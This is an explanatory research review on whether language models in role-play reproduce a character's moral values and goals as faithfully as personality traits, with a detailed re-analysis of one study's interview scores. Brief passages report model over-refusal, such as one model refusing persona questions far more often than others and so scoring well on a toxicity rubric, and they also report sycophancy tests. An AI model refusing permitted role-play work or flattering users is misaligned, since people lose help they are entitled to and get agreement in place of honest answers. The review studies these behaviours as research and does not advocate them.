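# Whether language models represent moral values and goals as faithfully as personality traits

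## What it means for a language model to play a character faithfully

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of a particular character. Services such as Character.AI and Replika let people talk with these characters, and researchers use models in character to simulate how opinions spread through a group. The character a model plays is its persona, and the written description of that character is the character profile. Persona fidelity is how closely the model's words and actions match the profile. Several research groups have found that models keep to the personality in a profile, such as how outgoing or anxious the character is, better than to the character's moral values and goals, and that the gap is widest when those values and goals are immoral. The usual explanation is the training that makes models safe and helpful.

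*Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares role-play field by field, using character profiles of about 700 words. Each profile has 38 fields, which cover biography, personality, relationships, motivations and abilities. One of the characters is Professor James Moriarty, the criminal mastermind of the Sherlock Holmes stories. His Goal field begins "to build and maintain an unassailable criminal empire spanning all of London", then adds control of the underworld, wealth, proof of his superior intellect and the removal of anyone who threatens the organisation. The paper lists his "exceptional emotional control" as an ability, but a psychologist would recognise it as the personality trait of low neuroticism, because he stays calm when others panic. The profile also has a Morality field, for moral standards or principles. A principle that matched his goal would be that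 other people's lives and property don't matter when they stand in his way.

A model that plays Moriarty as composed but not ruthless portrays only a calm professor of mathematics. His composure looks harmless on its own, although it serves his crimes. When Jun and colleagues ran an automatic classifier of moral content over his profile, it labelled the Goal field immoral but his emotional control moral.

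### How a model comes to play a character

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. That text includes novels, trial reports and forum quarrels, so a model that predicts it well must be able to continue a blackmailer's letter as readily as a sermon. At this stage the model does not speak as any particular character. It may also have learned a good deal about Moriarty, which complicates any test of how faithfully it plays him from a profile, because a convincing performance may draw as much on Conan Doyle's stories as on the profile.

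Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers train the model to imitate example answers to a set of instructions. Most of these answers sound like a patient, well-informed assistant, and the model learns that manner along with the content.

Preference tuning works from comparisons. Raters, human or automatic, see two answers to one request and choose the better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on such pairs. Let A be the chosen answer and B the rejected one, p the probability under the model in training, and p₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. DPO pushes up the quantity

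log [p(A) / p₀(A)] − log [p(B) / p₀(B)].

The formula requires A to become more likely relative to B than it was in the starting model. Safety and good manners affect training only through the raters' choices. If raters prefer warm and harmless answers, the model learns to give them, perhaps even in scenes that call for neither warmth nor harmlessness.

Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. No rater judges the tone, so any effect on role-play is a side effect. The open Olmo model that Jun and colleagues examined went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

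Training has two aims across these stages, and the debate about villains often fails to distinguish them. Safety tuning is meant to stop harmful output, such as instructions for making a poison, while helpfulness training is meant to make the model a cooperative, agreeable assistant. Either could spoil a portrayal of Moriarty. Safety tuning might make the model balk at a murder plot, and helpfulness training might turn his contempt for Holmes into courtesy, even in a scene with nothing dangerous in it. Together, they produce the assistant default, the helpful and polite character that a trained model shows when nobody has given it a persona.

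A language model is usually given a persona through a prompt, after training. A user or developer places the profile before the conversation, with an instruction to stay in character. This does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The profile is more text to condition on, so the model computes p(next token | profile, conversation so far). Developers can also train a persona into the weights, but a prompt of a few hundred words has to override tendencies learned over long training. Jun and colleagues think it fails to do so too often when the profile is immoral.

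### Traits, values, morality and goals

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to behave, think and feel in a certain way. Most research on personality in language models uses the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A value is something a person considers right or important. Moral values are those that concern right and wrong conduct, especially towards others. A goal is something a person is trying to achieve.

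Psychologists measure values with separate questionnaires. In Schwartz's value survey, people rate how far principles such as security, achievement or benevolence guide their lives. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, they rate how much considerations such as harm, fairness and loyalty count in their moral judgements. Many values are not moral. Moriarty's esteem for intellect, for example, is a value that a respectable scholar could share.

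Traits and goals can vary independently. Holmes and Watson pursue the same goal with very different temperaments, and a surgeon may have Moriarty's composure but use it to save lives. In *A New Big Five* (2006), the psychologists Dan McAdams and Jennifer Pals separate traits from goals in their definition of personality. They define it as an individual variation on the common human design, which develops within a culture through dispositional traits, "characteristic adaptations" and the story a person tells about their own life. Characteristic adaptations include goals and values. DeYoung (2014) started from this definition in developing his own theory of personality, and Jun and colleagues cite McAdams and Pals among the sources for the layout of their profiles.

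McAdams argued in *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?* that an adequate description of a person must include traits, but that traits alone yield only a "psychology of the stranger". We can notice traits in a fellow passenger on a train. Strivings, coping strategies and values take longer to learn because they belong to particular times, places and roles, whereas traits hold more or less everywhere. McAdams and Olson (2009) draw the same contrast between the person as actor, who has traits, and the person as agent, who has aims.

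A character can be sociable in almost every line, but a moral principle shows only when something is at stake, and a goal shows in choices across a stretch of plot. A short interview, for example, may never put Moriarty in a situation where he would kill someone. A low role-play score for values and goals might therefore be partly due to a scene that gave the model no chance to show them.

Traits are not trivial, though Jun and colleagues call them "surface-level", because a trait that is easy to display can still have a deep influence. McAdams and Olson report that in humans, traits predict mortality, divorce and occupational attainment about as well as IQ and social class do.

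### Where the line blurs

The definitions separate traits from morality more cleanly than the usual prompts and questionnaires do. For example, in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave models personalities using adjectives from a list of 104 pairs of opposites, each tied to one of the Big Five. They put "extremely" in front of each adjective. Their persona for low conscientiousness begins "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and continues through to "extremely careless".

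The same recipe for low agreeableness produces a prompt that contains "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest". Words such as "honest", "kind" and "moral" describe the high end of the scale. The overlap between personality and morality extends beyond this prompt. Fitz and colleagues checked their personas with the IPIP-NEO, a standard 300-item Big Five questionnaire that divides agreeableness into six facets, one of which is called Morality. Conscientiousness also has a moral side, since agreeing with the item "I break rules" lowers the score. Some psychologists prefer HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds Honesty-Humility to the Big Five.

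Trait words alone can describe a passable villain. Fitz and colleagues modelled the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism using low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high extraversion, a combination that earlier research had linked to the triad in humans. Adding low neuroticism would give a character close to Moriarty, even though the prompt would contain no goals or moral principles.

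Changing a model's personality traits can also affect its moral judgement. Fitz and colleagues found that the low-conscientiousness persona lowered models' scores on ETHICS, a benchmark of basic moral concepts. But in GPT-4.1 the personality prompts also altered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, so a persona described as "extremely careless" may just answer carelessly. In some other models, safety-related scores shifted even though MMLU scores hardly changed.

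The overlap suggests another explanation for the finding: models may struggle with morally bad content anywhere in a profile, rather than with values and goals in particular. Comparing "outgoing" with "wants to rule the underworld" can't separate the two explanations, because one is a harmless trait and the other is a bad goal. A better test would use a bad trait, such as dishonesty, and a harmless goal, such as winning a chess tournament. Models should portray the dishonesty well and the chess goal poorly if their difficulty is with values and goals, and the reverse if it is with bad content.

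### Three senses of "represent"

Saying that a language model represents a character can mean that it answers a questionnaire as the character would (self-report), speaks and acts as the character would (portrayal), or encodes the character in its internal activity (internal encoding). Researchers measure these differently, and a model that succeeds at one may fail at another.

Self-report is the easiest form of faithfulness to test. Fitz and colleagues give the model adjectives describing a character, then ask it to rate from 1 to 5 how accurately a statement such as "I get chores done right away" describes it. A model that has just read "extremely lazy" needs little more than a grasp of English to choose 1. That answer shows that the model has connected the description with the statement, but not that the character would leave the washing-up undone in a story ten exchanges later, when nobody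 is asking about chores.

Users of role-play services care about portrayal. To measure it, researchers put the model in an interview or a scene and score the transcript, often with a second language model called an LLM judge. Portrayal is hard to judge when the character is deceptive. Moriarty's Goal field includes staying invisible to the police, so a faithful Moriarty should seem like a mild academic when talking to an inspector. A judge that looks for open menace would mark down this portrayal even though it fits the profile. Self-report has the same problem, because a dishonest character has good reason to answer a questionnaire dishonestly.

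Internal encoding concerns the activations, the numbers that the network computes to produce each word. According to *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a 2026 study of role-play, a model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention, and then turns that intention into words. When a model drifts back to the assistant manner, the requested personality is often still present inside it but too weak to overcome the default. In such cases, an observer could find the character in the activations after it had disappeared from the transcript.

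The mismatch can also run the other way. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA and readily affirms natural selection. The portrayal is good, but it doesn't show whether the model has changed how it internally marks statements as true or false. *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this example to examine that question. Similarly, a model that delivers Moriarty's threats convincingly may have taken on something like his aims, at least for the length of the scene, or it may only have found the right words.

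### The claim as a set of premises

Researchers commonly test the claim by sorting characters into moral and immoral ones, according to a rating of how ethical their profiles are, and comparing the role-play scores of the two groups. The difference in score is the moral-immoral gap. To get from such a gap to the conclusion that training has left models worse at values and goals than at personality, one has to accept four premises:

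1. Models reproduce personality traits well, whether the profile sets a trait high or low.
2. Models reproduce values and goals less well, above all when these are immoral.
3. The scores measure persona fidelity, rather than how pleasant the character is, how well the story reads or how much opportunity the scene gave.
4. The training that makes models safe and helpful causes the shortfall. This premise has nothing to explain if the scores are misleading, and even with sound scores it needs evidence of its own, since values and goals might simply be harder to act out.

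## How reliably models reproduce personality traits

How well a model reproduces personality traits depends on what researchers ask it to do in character. Rating statements about oneself is the easiest task. Writing an essay or a social media post is harder, because the task doesn't mention the trait, and making a decision is harder still. There is strong evidence that models reproduce traits faithfully in self-ratings, but much less evidence that they do so in the harder tasks.

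### Questionnaires

Early studies were encouraging. *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that when models were given Big Five personas, their questionnaire scores and some features of their writing shifted to match. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, first circulated in 2023 and published in 2025) showed that a model's questionnaire scores could be as reliable as a person's. But *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues) points out that this reliability held only under particular prompts.

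Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Imperfectly Imperfect*. They gave questionnaires and puzzles to 473 British and American adults, then had four models simulate similar populations, in seven runs of 471 personas each. The prompt for each persona gave its demographics, a level for each Big Five trait, a score for Need for Cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) and a level of cognitive reflection (how readily someone questions a first, intuitive answer). The model then took the same tests in character, including a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

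To check whether the personas kept their assigned traits, the researchers fitted a straight line for each trait:

realised score = a + b × specified score + error.

The specified score comes from the prompt, and the realised score from the model's answers. R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in realised scores that the line accounts for. It runs from 0, when the specified score doesn't help predict the realised score, to 1, when all the realised scores lie exactly on the line.

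Suppose five personas have specified extraversion scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their answers give realised scores of 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 4. The best-fitting line has a slope b of 0.55 and an intercept a of 1.45. The squared distances of the realised scores from their average add up to 3.2, and their squared distances from the line add up to 0.175. R² is therefore 1 − 0.175/3.2, or about .95.

Across their seven runs, Weatherhead and colleagues found R² values of .79 to .96 for the Big Five traits, so the match was usually close. But R² can be high even when the model compresses scores towards the middle. In the example, it was .95 even though the shyest persona scored 2 instead of 1 and the most outgoing scored 4 instead of 5. The slope reflects this compression, since it would be 1 if the model had reproduced the levels exactly. The simulated populations differed from the human one mainly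 in how widely their scores spread.

This is still good evidence that models can maintain a personality. Many earlier studies pushed one trait to an extreme, whereas these personas combined five traits at graded levels, as real people do. The personas also reproduced most of the correlations between traits. For example, the more neurotic personas tended to be less agreeable, as in the human sample. But self-report is an easy test for a model, and in the runs with the closest match, the prompt even stated each trait as a number on a scale.

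The same personas imitated people much less well on tests of reflection. One question is how many cubic feet of dirt there are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and answer 27, although a hole contains no dirt. An unreflective persona should make some of these mistakes. In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got every puzzle right, whatever its assigned level of reflection. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made more of these errors when the assigned level was low. But on a newly assembled set of four puzzles, between 49% and 82% of their personas solved all four, compared with 8% of people.

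These results show that a prompt can steer how a model describes a character without steering how the character performs. They don't show that models fail at personality traits, because cognitive reflection isn't one of the Big Five. The researchers also told 100 of the less reflective Sonnet 4.6 personas that plausible wrong answers counted as correct role performance, and lures rose from none to 10.2% of the answers. The model could evidently produce the right kind of mistake at least sometimes, but it did so only when told that such mistakes were acceptable.

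### Questions that reveal what they measure

A questionnaire can also be too easy because its items reveal their purpose. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is easy to recognise as a measure of agreeableness. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a given item measured a given trait. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The models averaged .84 and .80 on two standard Big Five questionnaires. They averaged .10 on realistic exchanges that bear on the same traits, such as a disagreement over bringing a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

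Song and colleagues then compared what eight models reported about themselves with what they were likely to write. They used 520 pairs of a user's query and a possible response. In earlier research, 681 people had completed a personality questionnaire and rated how closely the responses matched their own thinking, which showed which responses appealed to extraverts, for example. For each trait, the researchers averaged the log-probability a model gave to the responses linked with it. They ranked the five traits by this average and compared the ranking with the one from the model's own questionnaire answers. The rankings from two questionnaires correlated at .77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The writing-based ranking correlated with them at only .26 and .11.

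A ranking of five things is noisy. For one large model, Qwen3-235B, the writing-based ranking agreed with the longer questionnaire at .90 and with the shorter one at .05. A second comparison is more convincing. On the longer questionnaire, the trait an item measured accounted for about half of the variation in the models' ratings, compared with 9% by chance. For the written responses, it accounted for less than 4% in every model, no more than a random grouping would. But these models had no assigned persona, and the study tested personas only on values. The results therefore show that a model can answer questionnaires consistently without having a consistent disposition, but they leave open whether an assigned trait carries over into behaviour.

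*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. One task measures risk-taking by how many cards the model decides to turn over when some carry a penalty. Another measures sycophancy by whether the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's contrary opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction known from humans, close to the 50% expected by chance.

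The researchers then prompted the models to be agreeable and tested whether they could detect this persona. They could detect it clearly from self-ratings of agreeableness under all three styles of prompt, but only weakly and inconsistently from sycophancy. A second persona, with strong self-regulation, also changed the self-ratings but not risk-taking in the card game.

The expected behaviour may not have been a good test of the trait. An agreeable person may hold firm on a moral dilemma, and in humans the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds .20. To address this problem, the same group's follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), compared Big Five items with items about a specific intention, such as intending to flip cards carefully in this game. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation,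 the intention items predicted behaviour about as well as they do in humans, with an average correlation of .40, excluding a test of implicit bias. The best Big Five correlations were .06 to .07, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

That comparison put the Big Five at a disadvantage, because the runs differed in random seed, sampling temperature and system prompt while the persona stayed the same. There was little reason for a model's extraversion to vary between runs, so there was little variation for its behaviour to correlate with. The intention items may have succeeded because the model had its own answers in context and stuck to them. When self-reports and behaviour were tested in separate conversations, the link between them disappeared for sycophancy. Detailed personas made self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't bring behaviour into line with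 them.

Even on a questionnaire written for language models, 25 models' self-descriptions failed to match their behaviour, except on verbosity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests whether this mismatch arises because psychologists' vocabulary for people doesn't fit models. Its 300 new items cover things that models do, such as needless refusals and flattering agreement, and each model answered every item 30 times.

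Questionnaire scores also vary with question order. Using a test framework called PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues gave 25 open models the same questions in 250 different orders. Each prompt included the earlier questions and answers, so the order changed what the model had just said about itself. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Step-by-step reasoning generally made the answers more variable.

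This instability matters less for strong personas than for subtle ones. Each trait score on the longer questionnaire averages eight to ten questions, so most of the fluctuations would cancel out if they were independent. Personas also changed the averages a lot. An antisocial persona scored lower on the desirable traits and higher on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, while a teacher persona did the opposite. A fluctuation of 0.3 won't hide the difference between a recluse and a socialite, but it could hide the difference between someone fairly outgoing and someone very outgoing.

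### Free writing

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, tested personality personas in both guided answers and free writing. They gave models 15 short personas, one for the high end, the low end and the middle (such as "neither extroverted nor introverted") of each Big Five trait. The models answered interview questions and wrote essays and social media posts as each persona. The interview questions came from a questionnaire, but the models answered in their own words instead of choosing a number.

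GPT-4o rated each sentence of a persona's writing from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait, and the researchers divided that scale into three equal bands. A persona's score is the share of its relevant sentences that fall in the band that matches the persona. If a disagreeable persona writes ten relevant sentences and six are cold or hostile enough, it scores 0.6. An average for the whole text could hide the other four. Human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sentences expressed more of a trait.

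These are the scores when GPT-4o also played the personas:

| Persona | Interview answers | Essays | Social media posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five high-end personas | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Introverted | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Neurotic | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Disagreeable | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Close-minded | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Careless | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Average of the five middling personas | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

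GPT-4o played the high-end personas, which are open, conscientious, extroverted, agreeable and emotionally stable, well in all three tasks. It played the low-end personas reasonably well in interviews, where the question points to the trait, but worse in the other tasks. The disagreeable persona dropped from 0.81 in interviews to 0.47 in posts. The careless persona dropped from 0.68 to 0.15, which means that about six in seven of its relevant sentences didn't sound careless. Moriarty's two most obvious traits are his composure and his contempt for others. His composure belongs to emotional stability, which scored 0.96 or more in all three tasks, but his contempt belongs with the disagreeable persona, which GPT-4o reproduced less reliably.

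The poor results for middling personas are partly due to the scoring method, which scores each sentence separately. Someone who is neither extroverted nor introverted might enjoy a noisy breakfast with friends and then want the evening alone. Every sentence in an account of that day could fall outside the middle band, even though the day as a whole fits the persona. This seems to have happened with extraversion, where the middling persona's sentences averaged close to 3 in all three tasks, but only 40% to 76% of them fell in the band. For openness, however, personas described as neither open nor close-minded averaged 4.03 in interviews, 4.58 in essays and 4.73 in posts, so GPT-4o was plainly writing as an open-minded person.

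The posts also have no human baseline for comparison. People often present themselves well online, and a disagreeable person may post a friendly birthday message, so nobody knows what score a faithful disagreeable persona should get. GPT-4o is an old model, and each persona was only a few words long. A fuller profile might give better results. Text length didn't cause the decline, since longer texts of up to about 300 words scored no worse, but this doesn't show whether a character fades over a long conversation.

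### Decisions

A model can imitate how a character speaks and still make choices the character would not make. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests choices with 11 invented characters. Ten are very high or very low on one Big Five trait, and one is average on all five. Each character has 1,000 written memories from ages 6 to 50. The characters face 64 situations, and psychologists decided how each character would respond. Each question gives four responses to one situation, one from the target character and three from other characters.

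The answer options can be very similar. In one question, all four characters file the same complaint about an injustice in their community. The right answer for a reserved character is the one who prepares beforehand, acts alone and keeps it short. The others recruit allies, moralise or assign blame.

In the main test, the model sees the character's occupation and some relevant memories but not the personality profile. The best of 16 models, Gemini-3.8-Flash, chose correctly 64.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a smaller set of questions, it scored 64.0%, while psychology students with the same information scored 80.8%. Much of the difficulty is in inferring the personality from the memories, which is a different skill from playing a personality described to it. When the model also saw the profile, it scored 77.7% on the full set. This score is respectable and more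 relevant to persona fidelity, although choosing a response from a list is easier than coming up with one.

Averaged over all models and memory-retrieval methods, accuracy was 57.9% for the highly conscientious character but only 28.1% for the one with low conscientiousness and 28.3% for the one with low openness. The last two figures are barely above guessing, even though the models could read the characters' memories. Each end of a trait had only one character, so some of the difference may come from the particular character rather than the trait. But carelessness and closed-mindedness were also the weakest of the low-end personas in GPT-4o's free writing.

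Weatherhead and colleagues gave their personas a freer choice. In one scenario, a doctor's advice about a medication conflicts with a video on social media, and the persona writes what it would do and why. About 30% of the human participants planned to consult regulators, journals or official guidance, compared with 70% to 92% of the personas, depending on the run. About 16% of the humans acted on the video's claim without expressing doubt, but almost none of the personas did. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the assistant's default preference for authoritative sources. However, they note that personas assigned a higher level of reflection consulted regulators more often, which counts against this explanation. The prompt did affect the answers, but the personas were still much more prudent than the humans overall.

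The wording of a persona also affects how far it changes decisions. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had Llama-3.3-70B play a foraging game with nine locations. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81. Locations further along are also closer to a predator, and an attack costs 10 points. From each persona's choices, the researchers estimated a number θ (theta) that describes its attitude to risk. They assumed that the persona values a location as

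V × (reward)^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ,

where V is the learned chance of escaping attack. When θ is 1, the persona weighs points at face value, so a reward of 81 counts about eight times as much as a loss of 10. When θ is 0.33, the same reward counts only about twice as much. When θ is 0, all rewards count the same and only safety matters. Values above 1 mean that the persona seeks risk.

In a small pilot with one model and ten simulated players per persona, the researchers compared three ways of writing five personas that ranged from cautious to bold. Direct descriptions, such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", produced average θ values from 0 to 1.35, and statements of attitude and intention produced nearly the same range. Big Five wording produced averages from 0.07 to 0.92, so even the boldest persona was slightly averse to risk.

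People with the same Big Five scores differ widely in how much risk they take, so extraversion shouldn't determine how much a lifelike persona gambles. The narrower range is therefore not a failure to portray the Big Five. The pilot does show that a persona can change decisions a great deal when the prompt describes the disposition that the decision calls for. This helps explain why the self-regulation persona of Han and colleagues made no clear difference to the card game. The prompt described a general capacity for self-control, and the model had to work out what that implied about turning over cards.

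### Which traits fail, and why

Shin and colleagues attribute their pattern to social desirability, since preference tuning may have taught models to sound open, conscientious and kind whatever the persona. Lee, Lim and colleagues found something similar in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2025), which introduced TRAIT, a large multiple-choice test based on everyday situations. Prompts had limited success in making models answer like someone with high psychopathy or low conscientiousness. Models' ordinary self-descriptions lean the same way. When Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after instruction training, the trained versions rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic.

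Social desirability doesn't predict the order of the failures very well. GPT-4o played the disagreeable persona far better than the careless or close-minded one, even though a disagreeable person is the direct opposite of a friendly assistant. Neurotic personas did well in essays, at 0.88, although few people wish to be neurotic. Middling personas did worst of all, yet a middling trait isn't shameful. Shin and colleagues count some of these personas as socially unpreferred, but a simpler explanation is that a description like "neither open nor close-minded" gives the model very little to write about.

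Another possibility is that models struggle with traits that get in the way of doing a task well. A good essay tends to show order and curiosity, which a judge will read as conscientiousness and openness. Anxiety is easier to combine with good prose, because an anxious narrator can describe the worry in every sentence. This would also explain the Claude Sonnet 4.6 personas that solved every puzzle, and the trouble models had recognising a careless character's choices. None of these studies tests this idea against social desirability, which would require separate ratings of how desirable each persona is and how much it interferes with the task.

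Models have trouble portraying some morally loaded traits, such as psychopathy and extreme disagreeableness, but also some fairly innocent ones, such as being careless or set in one's ways. So if values and goals prove harder to portray than traits, immorality may be only part of the reason.

### How far the premise holds

On questionnaires, models reproduce both ends of each trait scale well, and most levels in between when given a numerical profile. In interviews, they reproduce both ends well but not the middle. In free writing, they reproduce the desirable end of each trait well, and introverted and neurotic characters less closely. They do not reproduce careless and close-minded characters well in free writing, at least when the persona is only a few words long.

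The evidence on decisions is too mixed to support a general conclusion. A model given the full profile can usually pick the right response from a list, and a direct description of someone's attitude to risk can change how the model gambles when playing that person. A broad trait word gives much weaker control over specific behaviour, as the human evidence suggests it should. Any comparison between traits and values therefore has to score both on the same performance. If researchers scored traits from a questionnaire and goals from an acted scene, the traits would probably look better even if the model were equally faithful to both.

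## The study that compared personality, morality and goals field by field

Jun and colleagues came closest to scoring traits and values on the same performance. They had models play whole characters, scored the performances, and checked whether the scores depended on what each field of the profile contained. Their results are the most direct evidence for the claim that models portray personality better than morality and goals.

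The study has two quite different versions, the first from January 2026. The revision, listed in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML as *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, cuts the profile from 38 fields to 28. It replaces OpenAI's two GPT-oss models with Mistral-Small and Olmo-3.1-32B, and keeps Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v3.2. All of these models are open, so anyone can download their weights.

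The two versions also sort characters differently. In the January version, a rating model marked most fields as negative or positive, so a tragic childhood could count against a morally good character. In the revision, the model rated fields by how immoral or moral they were.

### The characters

The study uses 211 characters. In the January version, 109 of them came from 34 famous films, television series, anime and games, including *Breaking Bad*, *SpongeBob* and the Sherlock Holmes stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed a fan-written wiki page about each character into the standard profile.

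The other 102 characters are invented, so no model could have read about them in training. The researchers drew random combinations of attributes such as age, occupation and temperament, and kept those that Claude rated as coherent. GPT-oss-120B wrote a story about each group of three characters and further episodes about each character, and Claude condensed this material into profiles as well.

A model then rated the fields from 1 to 10. For the Big Five fields, 1 means very low and 10 very high. For the other fields in the revision, 1 means very immoral and 10 very moral. In January, scores below 5 counted as negative, which gave 106 positive and 105 negative characters overall. When a field was empty or unclear, the rater had to choose a score "around 4 to 6". That range includes scores on both sides of the cut-off, so a character with little moral content could count as either positive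 or negative.

### How the interviews work

The study uses the interview test from *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024). A language model picks settings from a list of 150 to suit the persona, then writes questions for five tasks. The model under test answers each question separately, so it never has to remember its earlier answers.

In Expected Action, the persona says what it would do in a situation. An interviewer might ask Moriarty how he would deal with a lieutenant who is talking to the police. In Action Justification, the persona explains why it did something. Linguistic Habits concerns vocabulary and tone, and Persona Consistency concerns facts and attributes from the profile. In Toxicity Control, the persona responds to provocation.

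An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, using a written rubric and a sample answer for every score. The PersonaScore is the average over the five tasks. Jun and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in the January version.

### How the scenes work

The scene test comes from *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which built it from novels. In that version, a model recreates a conversation from a book by playing each character in turn. An LLM critic then compares the result with the original dialogue and lists the flaws.

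Jun and colleagues have no original dialogue for their characters. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the profiles of a cast and writes three opening situations of a few sentences each. The model under test plays all three characters for up to 18 turns. The critic gives each flaw a severity from 1 to 5, and the score is

score = 100 − 5 × (total severity) + 1.5 × (number of turns).

The last term compensates for length, since longer scenes leave more room for mistakes. Suppose the critic finds three flaws in an 18-turn scene: Moriarty apologises warmly to Holmes (severity 4), uses modern slang (2) and forgets an old enemy (3). The total severity is 9, so the score is 100 − 45 + 27 = 82. Higher scores are better, and *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026), which describes the same test, gives the range as 0 to 100.

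Each scene gets three such scores. Anthropomorphism measures whether the characters behave like people, and Storyline Quality measures whether the scene develops naturally. Character Fidelity measures whether the characters match their profiles, so it is the closest to persona fidelity. Wang and colleagues divide it into language style, knowledge and background, personality and behaviour, and social relationships. Morals and goals have no category of their own, so a critic who notices that Moriarty is less ruthless than his profile describes would have to record it as a flaw in his behaviour.

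### Fame, format and morality

The January version tested whether models play famous characters, which they have read about in training, better than invented ones. In interviews they did, by 0.05 to 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In scenes, the result depended on length. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 5.1 points higher with famous characters than with invented ones in scenes of 6 turns, but 2.9 points lower in scenes of 24 turns. The two Qwen models showed a similar but smaller reversal. Models seem to start from what they remember of a famous character, such as Moriarty, and then rely increasingly on the conversation.

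In the revision, famous characters scored at most 0.06 higher than invented ones in interviews, but invented characters scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher in scenes. Rewriting the structured profiles as ordinary prose of 500 to 600 words changed interview scores by no more than 0.07. In scenes, the prose profiles raised the average for three models and lowered it for the other two, by up to 2.5 points.

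Immoral characters scored lower than moral ones in every model, by 0.20 to 0.36 in interviews and 5.2 to 8.4 points in scenes. Jun and colleagues attribute the gap to the training that makes models safe and agreeable. They test this explanation by comparing training stages and by changing how each word is selected.

The study describes the effects of fame and format as negligible next to the moral-immoral gap. That is fair for format but less so for fame in scenes, where Mistral-Small scored 3.3 points higher with invented characters than with famous ones, more than half of its moral-immoral gap of 5.9.

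### The toxicity rubric

The gap in interviews comes almost entirely from Toxicity Control. The model that writes the questions for this task is told to make them "designed to elicit highly toxic responses" from the persona. Samuel and colleagues score appropriate answers high and toxic ones low. This is a sensible test of whether a persona makes a model abusive, but it does not measure how faithfully the model plays a villain. If an interviewer sneers at Moriarty's intellect and he replies with a quiet threat, the answer is in character but gets a lower score.

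A model can score well on Toxicity Control by refusing to answer as the persona. In the tests by Samuel and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused persona questions about 8.5 times as often as any other model, often explaining that it was an AI assistant. It scored 4.94 for Toxicity Control but only 2.47 for Action Justification.

The revision gives a separate score for each task, so readers can recalculate the average without Toxicity Control. For Qwen3-8B, which has the widest interview gap, scores on the other four tasks add up to 18.34 for moral characters and 18.44 for immoral ones, a slight lead for the immoral characters. Toxicity Control adds 4.87 for the moral characters and 2.99 for the immoral ones. This brings the five-task averages to 4.64 and 4.29, putting the immoral characters 0.36 behind (calculated before rounding).

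The same calculation for all five models gives the following results. A minus sign means that immoral characters scored lower.

| Model | Toxicity Control, moral | Toxicity Control, immoral | Gap in the reported average | Gap without Toxicity Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.87 | 2.99 | −0.36 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.89 | 3.41 | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Small | 4.90 | 3.63 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
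| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.99 | 3.77 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.93 | 3.61 | −0.28 | −0.02 |

The gaps of 0.20 to 0.36 shrink to between a deficit of 0.08 and an advantage of 0.05. The reported average may also rank the models in the wrong order. Qwen3-8B seems to have the most trouble with immoral characters mainly because its villains were the most toxic, which may mean it played them well. Its villains also scored higher on Persona Consistency than its moral characters, by 4.73 to 4.61.

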